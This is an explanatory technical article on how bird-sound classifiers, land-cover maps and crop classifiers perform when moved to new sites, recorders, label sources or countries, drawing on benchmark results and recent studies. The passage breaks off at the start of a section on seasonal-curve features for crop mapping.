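Developers train bird classifiers mainly on focal recordings. A person hears a bird, points a microphone at it and uploads the recording, with the species' name, to an archive such as Xeno-canto. Monitoring projects then use the classifiers on soundscapes, which come from unattended recorders left in one place for weeks or months. These recorders pick up sound from all directions, so they capture every bird calling within range, along with wind, insects and traffic. Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues (2024), in *BirdSet*,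 consider soundscapes unsuitable for training large models because they cover few places and are expensive to label.

### What changes on the way to the field

| What changes | Focal recordings | Soundscape recordings | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | The bird is usually close | Birds sing at any distance within range | Covariate shift |
| Overlap | One bird dominates | Several species often sing at once | Covariate shift |
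| Noise | The recordist can avoid much of it | Wind, rain, insects and traffic | Covariate shift |
| Device | Directional microphone or phone | Fixed recorder that hears in all directions | Covariate shift |
| Species frequencies | Popular species, often near towns | Whatever lives at the site | Label shift |
| Calls and dialects | Those that people chose to record | Whatever the local birds produce | Concept shift |

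Distance is the easiest of these to test, because a loudspeaker can play the same song at several distances from a recorder. In *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance*, Gharibyan and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with one clean excerpt from each of 20 Los Angeles species, then ran the recordings through BirdNET, a widely used classifier. BirdNET identified 19 or 20 of the species at every distance up to 24 feet (7 metres). At 48 feet (15 metres) it identified 16, or 18 when also given the location. The recordings began to lose their upper frequencies well short of the distance at which BirdNET made more mistakes.

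These distances don't apply to wild birds, because the speaker played at a fixed, moderate volume. Gharibyan and Krishnamachari cite an earlier playback study of three species over longer distances, in which BirdNET's average recall was 92.2% up to 50 metres and 34.9% beyond. A site with dense vegetation could therefore seem to have fewer birds than an open one only because sound doesn't travel as far there.

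### Turning sound into a picture

Most bird classifiers treat sound as an image called a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Software makes the spectrogram by cutting a recording into very short frames and measuring the energy at each frequency. Perch 2.0, Google DeepMind's classifier for birds and other animals, takes a 20-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds and measures 128 frequency bands from 60 Hz to 16 kHz (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, *Perch 2.0*, 2025). A five-second window becomes a grid of 500 frames by 128 frequency bands, or 64,000 values.

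These settings limit what a model can learn. The Perch team removed all bat recordings from its training data because bats call at frequencies that the spectrogram cannot represent. BirdNET version 2.4 uses three-second windows, according to *DeepForestSound* (2026), and Perch 2.0 uses five-second ones. A longer window is more likely to contain a whole song, but also more likely to contain a second bird.

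Coarse frequency bands can also hurt detection. Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, built a sound detector on a network that divided the spectrogram into eight strips of about 1 kHz each, wider than the frequency range of many calls. Adding a component that restored finer detail raised the detector's F1 at new sites from 0.35 to 0.44.

Normalisation puts loud and quiet recordings on a common scale, and it can also remove steady noise. In *Localized time-frequency representation learning for bioacoustic classification in complex soundscapes*, Hexeberg, Chitre and colleagues (2025) estimate the background level separately at each frequency and keep only sound well above it. This removes a constant insect hum at 6 kHz, but it may also remove a distant bird's call that is barely louder than the hum.

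### One label for a whole file

Suppose a 60-second recording has the label "robin", and a developer cuts it into twelve five-second windows. The robin sings in only two of them. If the developer gives every window that label, ten of the twelve labels are false positives, an error rate of 83%. A wren also sings in the background of six windows, but the recordist did not list it. If the developer treats unlisted species as absent, the wren labels for those six windows are false negatives.

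An error rate of 83% would ruin a model that only had to separate robins from one other species, but it does less harm with thousands of species because the errors spread out. Windows containing only wind occur in recordings of every species, so the model learns to assign each species a low probability for wind. Robin song occurs mostly in files labelled "robin", so the model can still learn to associate it with robins. The false positives do more harm when a background sound occurs mainly with one species. If most recordings of dippers, which live along fast streams, contain rushing water, the model learns from the empty windows to associate rushing water with dippers, just as a camera-trap model can learn to associate a boulder with coyotes.

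The missing labels lower a model's score for a species even when its song is clear. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 windows of wren song labelled "wren" and another 1,000 in which a wren sings in the background but only the foreground bird is labelled. Even an ideal model will learn that wren song is labelled "wren" only half the time, so it will give a perfectly clear wren a score of about 50%.

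To avoid empty windows, BirdNET and the first version of Perch were trained on the parts of each file with the strongest signal, which assumes that the named bird is the most prominent sound. For Perch 2.0, van Merriënboer and colleagues compared this with choosing windows at random. Training on random windows worked just as well for ranking soundscape windows and better for naming the most probable species, with 66.5% accuracy against 61.9%. They suggest that self-distillation made the selection unnecessary. In self-distillation, a second classifier inside the model makes its own predictions, and the main classifier learns from them as well as from the file's label. If a file is labelled "robin" but the second classifier finds no robin in a window, its prediction can partly offset the false label.

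Patel and Yin (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Avian Bioacoustics Under Sparse Positive Labels*, deal with the missing labels by treating an unlisted species as unknown. For each window and species, let s be the predicted probability, and let y be 1 if someone has confirmed the species and 0 otherwise. The loss is

−[y log s + λ(1 − y) log(1 − s)]

The weight λ scales the penalty for predicting a species that the labels don't list. With λ = 1, an unlisted species counts as absent, and a smaller λ reduces the penalty. The test used BirdCLEF+ 2026, a competition dataset in which only 1.8% of the possible pairs of window and species have a confirmed label. In the combined model, the weighting raised F1 over all pairs from 0.36 to 0.60, while average precision, which depends only on how the model ranks the windows, stayed at about 0.55. The weighting therefore changed the level of the scores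 more than their order. The F1 gain may not come entirely from this weighting, because the version without it gave extra weight to rare labels instead.

### BirdSet, Perch and BirdNET

BirdSet is the main public benchmark for how well classifiers trained on focal recordings work on soundscapes. Rauch and colleagues assembled about 520,000 training recordings of nearly 10,000 species from Xeno-canto, totalling over 6,800 hours. They also collected more than 400 hours of soundscapes from eight projects, in which experts had marked about 170,000 vocalisations. Seven of these sets are for testing, and the eighth, from Powdermill Nature Reserve in Pennsylvania, is for choosing among versions of a model. In *AudioFM* (2026), the High Sierra Nevada set pairs 5,460 five-second focal segments of 21 species with 12,000 soundscape windows.

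The usual metric is ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random window with the species higher than a random window without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results that *MetaPerch* (Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer, 2026) compiled for both versions of Perch and for its own model.

| Test site | Species | Hours | Perch 1.0 | Perch 2.0 | MetaPerch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 132 | 21 | 0.700 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
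| Colombia and Costa Rica | 89 | 34 | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| Hawaii | 25 | 51 | 0.760 | 0.912 | 0.900 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 21 | 17 | 0.860 | 0.915 | 0.909 |
| Europe | 51 | 0.8 | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.937 |
| Northeastern United States | 81 | 285 | 0.910 | 0.973 | 0.971 |
| Southern Sierra Nevada | 56 | 33 | 0.830 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| Mean | | | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.906 |

Peru is still the hardest site, with heavy background noise and many overlapping songs. Even at the other sites, a high ROC-AUC does not mean a model will produce a reliable species list. Perch 2.0's mean average precision across species (cmAP) is only 0.431, because most species are absent from most windows and even a low false-alarm rate can produce enough false detections to outnumber the true ones. BirdSet also has no matching test on focal recordings, so these scores measure how well models work on soundscapes but not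 how much their performance drops between focal recordings and soundscapes.

Perch 2.0 was trained on 1.54 million recordings from four archives, mainly Xeno-canto and iNaturalist, and has 14,795 classes, nearly all of them animal species. To prepare it for overlapping song, the team mixed windows from up to about five recordings and trained the model to identify every labelled species in the mix, however faint. The scores above come from the released model, without fine-tuning on BirdSet.

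MetaPerch uses information that recordists upload along with the species. During training, it also learns to predict the location, the season and any listed background species. Adding these tasks to the same kind of model raised its mean ROC-AUC from 0.891 to 0.906. The gain was 0.045 in Peru and 0.026 in Hawaii, but no more than 0.016 anywhere else. MetaPerch matches Perch 2.0 without using self-distillation or Perch 2.0's extra task of recognising which recording a window came from.

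BirdNET has no comparable score. Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, left it out of their BirdSet tests because BirdNET's training data overlap with the test recordings. Version 2.4 covers more than 6,000 bird species and was trained on millions of vocalisations, mostly from Xeno-canto and the Macaulay Library, a similar archive at Cornell University. The BirdNET team also offers a model that predicts which species occur at a given place and time of year, so users can filter out implausible detections.

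A successor, BirdNET version 3.0, is in development. In its release notes, BirdNET (2025) describes a preview with a much larger and more diverse training set, more non-bird species and variable-length windows, but warns that its performance may not reflect that of the final model. A later release, preview 3.1, was still for research and evaluation only, according to *BirdNET v3.0 Models (GPU-native full + regional catalog)*.

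### Training for unfamiliar sound

Developers can also make the training itself harder. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, estimated, for each training spectrogram x, the small change δ that would most increase the model's error. They then trained the model f to give nearly the same output with and without that change, by minimising

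loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × loss(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, and λ sets the weight of the second. No value in the spectrogram could change by more than 0.1, so the altered version looked much like the original. Such changes easily cause errors in a model that depends on faint details of clean recordings, and the second term discourages that dependence. The method also slightly disturbs the model's internal numbers during training.

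Adversarial training raised the mean cmAP over the seven test sites from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares each sound with learned examples of every species. AudioProtoPNet improved most in Peru (from 0.25 to 0.32) and the northeastern United States (from 0.37 to 0.44), and did not improve in Hawaii or Europe. Heinrich and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger where the training and test sounds differed more. The rank correlation was only 0.43 for this method, though it was 0.75 for a less effective variant. Seven sites are too few to establish the pattern. The method needs no new recordings, but a cmAP of 0.32 in Peru is still low.

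MAST uses unlabelled recordings, which field recorders produce in abundance. Xu and colleagues first hid parts of spectrograms from unlabelled soundscapes, including about 660 hours from an Indonesian rainforest, and trained a network to fill them in. They then trained it to find animal sounds, using expert labels from one day at one rainforest site. Finally, they did two rounds of self-training, in which they ran the detector on unlabelled recordings, trained it on its own confident detections and then trained it again on the expert labels. They repeated the experiment with bird recordings from Doñana National Park in Spain.

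| F1 for detecting animal sounds | Rainforest, same site and day | Rainforest, new site | Doñana, familiar conditions | Doñana, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector (FCOS) | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Network pretrained on general audio | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| MAST before self-training | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| MAST after self-training | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

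A developer who tested only at the familiar rainforest site would see almost no difference between the standard detector and MAST before self-training. They would also reject the self-trained version, even though it was the best of the four at a new site. That version still missed about half of the sounds at the new site, and 30% of its detections there were wrong. Training order also mattered. When Xu and colleagues mixed the detector's own labels with the expert ones in a single step, only 16% of its detections at the new site were correct.

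MAST detects animal sounds but does not identify species. Coarse tasks like this also transferred better with camera traps, so a species classifier may gain less from the same training. The team also found that spreading labelled clips over the day can improve a detector, which should help projects with a small budget for labels. With 1,000 labelled clips of about ten seconds each, a standard detector's F1 was up to 0.13 higher than when people labelled clips in sequence from the start of the recording.

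### What a score of 0.8 means at another site

Many users keep only detections above a fixed score, such as 0.8. This works across sites only if a given score corresponds to the same chance that the species is present at each site. A classifier is calibrated if the species is present in 80% of the windows that score 0.8, in 30% of those that score 0.3, and so on. Schwinger and colleagues tested the calibration of four classifiers on BirdSet. They sorted the scores into 15 bins, compared the average score in each bin with the share of windows that contained the species, and averaged the differences, giving fuller bins more weight.

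The error in Perch 2.0's scores was 1.4 percentage points in the northeastern United States, 11.0 in Peru, 15.9 in Hawaii and 22.5 at Powdermill. Its scores were too low at every site. AudioProtoPNet's scores were on average 11.9 points too high in the northeastern United States but 1.2 points too low in Hawaii. Perch's error was only 0.9 points when all the test sites were pooled, less than at any single site, so a pooled error can be small even when local errors are large.

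Some of this variation may reflect differences in how often birds sing. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 2 points for a species present in 2% of windows and 25 points for one present in 25%. Experts marked about 2,500 vocalisations per hour at Powdermill and about 180 in the northeastern United States, so scores that are too low everywhere would produce a larger error at Powdermill. The European recordings don't fit this explanation, because they contain a lot of song and Perch's error there was only 3.0 points.

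If background birds often lack labels in the training files, that could also help explain Perch's low scores. It can't be the whole explanation, because AudioProtoPNet was also trained on Xeno-canto files and its scores were mostly too high.

A small amount of local data can correct the scores. Platt scaling takes the model's log-odds z for a species and computes

corrected score = σ(z/T + b)

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability, T stretches or compresses the scores and b shifts them. For example, with T = 1 and b = 1, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.54. Schwinger and colleagues fitted T and b for each species on the first ten minutes of each test set. In Hawaii, the average amount by which Perch's scores were too low fell from 15.9 points to 2.2. In Peru it fell only from 10.9 to 7.0.

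The correction transferred poorly. When one pair of Platt scaling parameters, T and b, was fitted for all species at Powdermill and applied to AudioProtoPNet in Hawaii, the model's average error grew from 1.2 points to 12.4. Ten minutes of local recordings also provide only 120 windows, and there are no positive examples of a species that doesn't sing in them. Platt scaling also keeps a species' scores in the same order, so it can make a threshold more trustworthy but cannot help the model recognise the species.

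### Birds from outside the training region

BirdSet tests models on unfamiliar recorders but doesn't hold out regions, because Xeno-canto may have focal recordings from near the test sites. Patel and Yin show how much location information can help a model. On BirdCLEF+ 2026, a table of how often each species occurs by site, month and hour had an average precision of 0.46 without using sound, slightly above the 0.44 of a simple classifier that used it. Patel and Yin kept each 60-second file whole when they split the data, but they didn't hold out sites. Such a table would have no local records for a new site.

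Hexeberg and colleagues trained a classifier on 103 bird species from Singapore, with separate classes for different calls, and tested it on 11,092 Xeno-canto recordings of 95 of these species made elsewhere. It detected the labelled species in 27.8% of the recordings. This test was lenient in one respect, since one correct detection per recording was enough and false alarms did not count. The classifier's F1 score in Singapore was 0.79, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

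Geography alone does not explain the low rate abroad. The six species that the classifier never detected had only one to seven training examples each. The large-tailed nightjar also had only seven, all from one 15-second recording, yet the classifier found it in 66 of 112 recordings. Of the 46 it missed, 17 contained a call type absent from the training data. This difference in calls is concept shift in the sense that the class sounds different, but it is weak evidence of regional dialects, because nightjars in Singapore may also make the call even though the training data did not include it.

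BirdNET as released had an F1 of 0.62 in Singapore, even with its choices limited to the 103 species. Hexeberg and colleagues fine-tuned it by training new final layers on local sounds, which raised the F1 to 0.88. Combining it with their own classifier, which classifies each call in isolation, raised the F1 to 0.95. All of these scores are probably too high for a new site in Singapore, because the team split the labelled sounds at random, so calls from one recording could be in both the training and test data. Almost two-thirds of the sounds also came from Xeno-canto, which BirdNET had already been trained on.

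## Land-cover maps trained on the labels of older maps

A land-cover map assigns every piece of ground to a class such as forest, cropland or grassland. Developers who train a model to draw such a map often copy the labels from an earlier map. This gives them millions of labels at almost no cost, but the labels include the earlier map's mistakes and follow its class definitions.

### From satellite pixels to a map

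Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites measure how strongly the ground reflects sunlight in bands from visible to short-wave infrared light. Ten of these bands provide the features for each 10-by-10-metre pixel. A developer trains a classifier on labelled pixels, then uses it to label the rest. Many developers use a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees.

One image is often not enough to separate the classes. *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* (Bilson, McCrory and Pustogvar, 2025) used images of Scotland taken on 1 June, when some fields were bare soil and others were already green, so cropland had the most varied colours of any class and overlapped with the rest. Most developers instead combine images from a whole year. AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model, condenses a year of data from several satellites into an embedding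 of 64 numbers per pixel, which users can download and feed to a simple classifier.

Labels are harder to get than images. Hester, Martins and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning with less* that labelling a 256-by-256-metre square well, at one-metre resolution, can take half an hour or more. At half an hour each, the 1,000 squares they labelled in Mississippi would take 500 hours, and the whole state would take nearly a million hours. They labelled the squares by hand and used an older national map only to choose a varied set, although copying that map's labels would have taken no labelling time.

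### Cropland in Maine

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) checked a model trained on labels copied from the Cropland Data Layer (CDL) against human judgement. The CDL is the US Department of Agriculture's annual crop map, and is itself the output of a classifier that the department trains on farmers' reports of what they grew. It has 254 classes at a resolution of 30 metres. The team merged the classes into cultivated land, which included hay and orchards, and everything else, which included pasture and fallow fields.

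Only about 3% of Maine is cultivated, so a random sample would have contained very little farmland. The team laid a grid over the state with cells about 8 km apart, cut out squares 2.24 km wide and kept those with at least 10% of their pixels cultivated. This left 192 squares, with about 22% of their area cultivated. The sample is suitable for testing whether a model can distinguish cultivated from uncultivated land, but a model's accuracy on it is not an estimate of its accuracy across the whole state.

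A random forest trained on the AlphaEarth embeddings of 172 squares agreed with the CDL on 93.75% of the pixels in the other 20. Training it on 60,000 pixels with copied labels, half of them cultivated, instead of all 8.6 million lowered agreement by only 1.3 points, to 92.45%.

Agreement with the CDL does not show which of the two is right when they differ, so the team drew 385 random points in a separate block of southern Maine, about 11 by 9 km and at least 2 km from any training square. Two people independently judged each point from aerial and satellite photographs without seeing the CDL label. They agreed on 351 points. The team used the more confident answer for 28 of the others, and the two people settled the last six together. The final reference labels had 61 cultivated points and 324 others.

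Precision, which map makers call "user's accuracy", was 69.3% for the CDL and 86% for the model on cultivated land. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Compared with the reference labels | CDL | Model trained on the CDL |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 91.7% | 95.3% |
| Points labelled cultivated | 75 | 59 |
| Of these, correct | 52 (69.3%) | 51 (86%) |
| Cultivated points missed | 9 of 61 | 10 of 61 |

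The model outperformed the CDL only because it had fewer false alarms, 8 compared with 23. It detected no more of the cultivated land than the CDL did. The difference in false alarms affects estimates of farmland made by counting pixels. At these points, the CDL would give a cultivated share of 19%, compared with 15% for the model and 16% for the human interpreters.

The model was right and the CDL wrong at 22 points, and the reverse was true at eight. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.6% of the time. But the result comes from one block and 61 cultivated points, and the interpreters worked from photographs, not field visits. They also recorded the main land cover around each point, which may favour a smooth map over a speckled one. TerraMind, a larger model the team fine-tuned for the same task, agreed with the reference labels at 93.5%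 of the points, which was not clearly better than the CDL. So a model trained on a map's labels will not always be more accurate than the map.

### Isolated errors and consistent ones

A model can be more accurate than its training labels because random label noise doesn't move the decision boundary. If the old map randomly mislabels 100 of 1,000 nearly identical hay pixels, the classifier still labels all 1,000 "cultivated", which corrects the 100 errors.

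A consistent bias in the old map can grow in the new one. If the old map labels 700 of 1,000 pixels of rough pasture as hay, a cultivated class, the classifier will output "cultivated" for all 1,000. If the old map mislabels only 300, the classifier will correct them, unless they share a feature that the embedding captures, such as wet ground.

The Maine data cannot show how much of the CDL's error is of each kind, as Mughees and colleagues acknowledge. The CDL was wrong at 32 of the 385 points. The model was right at 22 of these, so it had not learned those errors, but it repeated the CDL's wrong label at the other ten. Those ten could reflect consistent bias, pixels that are hard for any classifier, or mistakes by the interpreters. To find out, the team would need enough additional points in each land-cover type to check whether the shared errors are concentrated in one of them, such as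 pasture.

Some of the 22 corrections may be due only to the embeddings' finer resolution. Each 30-metre CDL cell covers nine 10-metre pixels, which all receive its label. Where a cell labelled "cultivated" straddles the boundary between a field and forest, its forest pixels also get that label, although their embeddings still resemble forest.

The model trained on 2023 data agreed with the CDL on 92.5% to 93.8% of test pixels in every year from 2018 to 2023. But this test also could not detect mistakes that the CDL makes every year and the model had learned, because the team scored each year's predictions against that year's CDL.

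### CORINE labels in BigEarthNet

BigEarthNet, a collection of European satellite images labelled from the CORINE map, shows why consistent errors matter for transfer. Some of the ten countries it covers made their part of CORINE by eye from satellite images, while others combined national survey data with automatic processing. Kondylatos and colleagues cite comparisons with field surveys that put CORINE's reliability below 90%. *Continental-scale land cover mapping at 10 m resolution over Europe (ELC10)* (2021) describes a newer map whose overall accuracy was 18% higher than CORINE's, though part of that difference comes from CORINE's coarser resolution.

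If a developer trains a model on nine of the countries and tests it on the tenth, a drop in the score could mean that the tenth country's land looks different, that its mapmakers used a different method, or both. The developer cannot tell which from the labels alone.

Kondylatos and colleagues trained a network to estimate how noisy each label is likely to be, which raised F1 on BigEarthNet from 0.748 to 0.754. The test labels also came from CORINE, so this small gain shows that the network got better at predicting CORINE's labels, but not whether it got better at identifying land cover.

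### What different label errors cost

Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, added four kinds of error to good labels and measured how much each reduced a model's score. They moved the labels sideways (shift), redrew them in larger blocks (coarse), loosened the outlines (boundary) or deleted some objects (omission). All four errors are common when someone lays an older map over a new image.

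To compare the types of label error fairly, the team damaged the labels by the same amount with each type. They measured damage by intersection over union, the area that two maps both assign to a class divided by the area that either assigns to it. If two outlines of 100 pixels each share 80, the value is 80/120, or 0.67. The team adjusted each type of error until the average over classes was 0.85 or 0.70, then trained models on the damaged labels and scored them against undamaged labels using the same measure.

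At the 0.70 level, the average loss ranged from 2 to 15 points on nine datasets. Coarse labels did the most harm on four datasets, omissions on three and loose boundaries on two. Shifted labels did the least harm on all nine. This may be because the shifts went in random directions, so their effects partly cancelled out, while omissions always remove the same class. That can't be the whole explanation, because shifts remained the least harmful when the team made them one-sided. For classes that cover large areas, such as farmland, Saif and colleagues advise improving the labels' resolution, outlines and completeness before their alignment.

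The benchmark also included three datasets that pair a real older land-cover map with more detailed reference labels for the same area. NLCD is the US national land-cover map, and MODIS is a satellite sensor used to make a coarse global map. The last column is the score with reference labels minus the reported loss.

| Dataset and older map | Older map's own score | Models trained on reference labels | Models trained on the older map |
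|---|---|---|---|
| Chesapeake, NLCD (30 m) | 57 | 82 | 60 |
| EnviroAtlas, NLCD (30 m) | 48 | 54 | 30 |
| DFC2020, MODIS (500 m) | 68 | 40 | 35 |

The models scored higher than the map that had supplied their labels only on the Chesapeake data, by about three points. On the EnviroAtlas data, they scored far lower. The comparison is rough because the maps were scored on the training and validation images and the models on the test images. It still suggests that the Maine result depended on an easy task, with two classes that the embeddings already separated well.

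A small set of good labels can train a better model than a large set of bad ones. Burned-land models trained on a quarter of the images with clean labels scored 14 points higher than models trained on all the images with labels coarsened at the harsher level, 0.70. At the milder level, the larger set was better. The test on land cover in France showed no clear difference. Two loss functions designed to tolerate wrong labels changed the average loss by little more than a point.

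The benchmark leaves out outdated labels and errors in which one class replaces another, such as pasture labelled as hay. These are the errors most likely to matter in CORINE and the CDL.

### Software that looks for bad labels

Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, did swap classes. They used two collections of satellite and aerial images with one label per image, changed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels, and ran three methods for finding the wrong ones:

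- TopoFilter keeps images that form a dense cluster with others of the same label in the network's feature space.
- Area under the margin tracks how far the score of the assigned label exceeds that of its strongest rival during training, and removes images for which this margin stays low.
- Confident learning looks for images to which a trained network confidently gives a different label.

When 10% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 points, and removing the suspected errors recovered 2.6 of those points. Removing them raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 points when 30% of the labels were wrong and 15.5 points when 50% were wrong. In the worst case, it reduced the share of wrong labels from 10% to 1.8%, and from 30% to 11.3%.

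When 70% of the labels were wrong, the cleaning methods often failed. When the errors were spread evenly across the classes, TopoFilter and area under the margin sometimes discarded more than 90% of the training images, and the networks trained on the rest did worse. When the errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes, cleaning did not reliably reduce the share of wrong labels, and accuracy mostly fell.

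All three methods look for labels that don't fit the pattern in the data. If an old map labels most wet pasture as hay, that mistake is the pattern, and the methods may flag the few correct labels instead. A consistent bias can therefore escape detection even if it affects only a small share of all the labels. The experiment did not test this directly, because the wrong labels depended on an image's class and not on its content. It also used whole images with balanced classes, so the gains may be smaller for maps, which have many mixed pixels and rare classes.

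### Keeping only stable pixels

Another way to clean copied labels is to use only pixels whose label has stayed the same for years. Land cover usually changes slowly, so a pixel labelled forest in three successive maps is probably still forest. Bilson and colleagues selected training pixels this way from the annual maps of the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology. They required the same class in the three previous years and a probability above 95% from the classifier that made the maps.

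Keeping only pixels whose label stays the same from year to year removes most isolated errors. If a two-class map gets 10% of pixels wrong, independently each year, only 0.1% will be wrong three years in a row, which is about one in 700 of the pixels with an unchanged label. But errors that recur every year pass this filter, just as correct labels do. The probability threshold does not help much, because the probabilities come from the same classifier and can be high for mistakes it has learned well.

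The filter also removed most of the variety in the training data. In a 20 by 20 km area of Scotland, it kept 189,142 pixels, or 4.7%. Of the team's six broad classes, wetland did not occur in the area and no "other" pixel passed both tests, so a model trained on the selection can never output "other". Pixels at the edges of fields and woods are also less likely to pass, as is land that moves between crops and grass. Strict agreement rules for volunteer votes cause the same problem because they remove hard images along with wrong labels.

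Bilson and colleagues drew their test pixels from the same 4.7%, so their scores are weak evidence of accuracy in the rest of the area. They also did not train a model on unfiltered labels for comparison, which was not the aim of their study. A fair test would be to train one model on stable pixels and another on randomly selected pixels, then score both against field observations that include edges and recently changed land.

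Requiring labels to be stable over time can also conflict with a map's purpose. The US Department of Agriculture offers a version of the Cropland Data Layer (CDL) that counts a pixel as cultivated if it had a crop in at least two of the previous five years. Mughees and colleagues chose not to use it because it barely changes from year to year and they wanted separate labels for each year.

### Three definitions of a tree

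Even labels without mistakes can be wrong for a new user, because map makers define the classes differently. Three free global maps have a resolution of 10 metres: Dynamic World, from Google and the World Resources Institute; WorldCover, from the European Space Agency; and a map from the software company Esri. *Global 10 m Land Use Land Cover Datasets* (2022) sets out their definitions side by side. The smallest mapped areas in the table come from *Evaluating the Role of Training Data Origin for Country-Scale Cropland Mapping* (2023).

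| | Dynamic World | Esri | WorldCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Dense vegetation, taller and darker than its surroundings | Dense vegetation about 15 feet (4.6 m) tall or more | At least 10% tree cover, including olive and oil palm plantations |
| Crops | Planted or plotted cereals, grasses and crops | The same, but below tree height and including fallow plots | Annual crops that can be harvested within 12 months of sowing |
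| Grass | Open, uniform grass with little or no taller vegetation | The same, including pastures, lawns and open savanna | At least 10% herbaceous cover and under 10% woody cover; may include unused cropland |
| Smallest area mapped | 250 m² | 250 m² | 100 m² |

Suppose a 100-square-metre pixel in a West African field left fallow this year is mostly grass, with one tree's crown shading 15 square metres. WorldCover's definition makes it trees, because tree cover exceeds 10%. Esri's makes it crops, because a fallow plot counts as cropland and one tree is not dense vegetation. The rule used in Maine excludes fallow land from the cultivated class. Dynamic World's definition does not mention fallow land, so its annotators could reasonably choose crops or grass. Each of these labels is correct under its own definition, but a model that reproduces one set of labels will score zero on such pixels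 when tested against a set that labels them differently.

This is concept shift. If such fields cover 20% of a region, a model that has learned Esri's definition perfectly can score at most 80% against labels that follow WorldCover's. The developer needs labels that follow the new definition, or field records that can be converted to it. For example, if a survey records tree cover as a percentage, its records can be converted to labels using a threshold of either 10% or 30%.

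Researchers who compare maps usually merge or drop the classes that don't match. *Local vs. Global* (2024) compares a locally trained map with the three global ones and leaves out classes such as mangroves and herbaceous wetland. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues, 2026) drops "pasture" and "natural vegetation" from the 2021 field labels because both overlapped with "shrub land" and neither label existed in the earlier years. Even then, some areas labelled as built-up looked much like bare soil or shrub land.

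Merging classes makes scores comparable but also hides errors. If grass and shrubs are merged, confusing them doesn't lower a model's score. Merging whole classes also cannot fix a difference in tree-cover thresholds, because sparsely wooded pixels are still labeled "trees" on one map and something else on another.

### How accurate the global maps are, and where

*Comparative validation of recent 10 m-resolution global land cover maps* (Xu, Tsendbazar and colleagues, 2024) tested the three maps for 2021 against more than 21,000 sites labelled by regional experts. It merged the classes into seven, one of which combined shrubs, grass and wetland plants. Esri's map came last in this test, although it had been well ahead in the makers' own figures.

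| | Accuracy reported by the makers | Independent test, seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCover | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| Dynamic World | 73.8% | between the other two |
| Esri | 85.0% | 73.4% |

Merging classes probably explains part of the rise in WorldCover's score, since its makers had tested it on more classes. Esri gave few details of how it tested its map. An earlier global comparison scored all three maps against labels made for Dynamic World, some of which Esri had also used to train its map.

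The scores also depend on how testers handle small shifts in position. At this resolution, an offset of one pixel can put a reference label on the wrong side of a field edge. Xu and colleagues found that a strict pixel-by-pixel comparison underrated the maps, while accepting any label in the neighbourhood overrated them. They preferred to accept either the pixel's own label or the most common one around it.

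All three maps were less accurate in mixed landscapes and in some countries, including Mozambique, Tanzania, Nigeria and Spain. A global average accuracy can therefore mislead someone working in these places. According to *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023), the makers of the Esri map published no separate accuracy figures for African countries.

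Small fields are one likely reason for the lower accuracy in parts of Africa. In the Senegalese data of Lisaius and colleagues, more than 90% of the labelled fields were smaller than two hectares, and cowpea fields in 2021 averaged 0.24 hectares. A square field of that size is about 49 metres wide, or roughly five pixels. Sixteen of its 25 pixels (64%) lie along the edge, compared with about 8% in a square field of 25 hectares. In edge pixels, a slight misalignment mixes the crop with whatever grows next to it.

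The maps can work well in parts of Africa. Mughees and colleagues cite a test in Togo in which WorldCover was 88.0% accurate at separating cropland from other land. A random forest made for Togo reached 89.7% with one set of embeddings and 85.9% with AlphaEarth's, although the AlphaEarth data came from a later year than the test labels. The local model therefore had little or no advantage over the global map on this simple task. These accuracies do not measure how well a model would tell one crop from another.

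## Crop classifiers moved between the United States and India

Crops are harder to tell apart in satellite images than cropland and forest, because many crops look alike for weeks at a time. Corn and soybeans, for example, are both green in July. A crop classifier therefore depends heavily on how its features describe the growing season. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (Goyal, Sar and colleagues, 2026) compared four sets of features in US counties that had supplied no training data, and then between the United States and India. The set that worked best in new US counties was one of the worst when classifiers were moved between the two countries.

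### Four ways to describe a field

Three of the sets are engineered, meaning people chose what to compute. The spectral set consists of the median reflectance over the growing season in each of six Sentinel-2 bands, from blue to short-wave infrared. It describes a field's colour but not when the colour changed.

The greenness set uses the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI):

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

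Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, and the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) measures this contrast. A dense crop that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has an NDVI of 0.8, while bare soil that reflects 30% of near-infrared and 20% of red has an NDVI of 0.2. The set consists of the year's highest and lowest NDVI, the difference between them, and the date of the peak.

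The seasonal-curve set, also called harmonic features, comes from fitting one smooth wave per year:

y(t) = c + a cos(2πt) + b sin(2πt)

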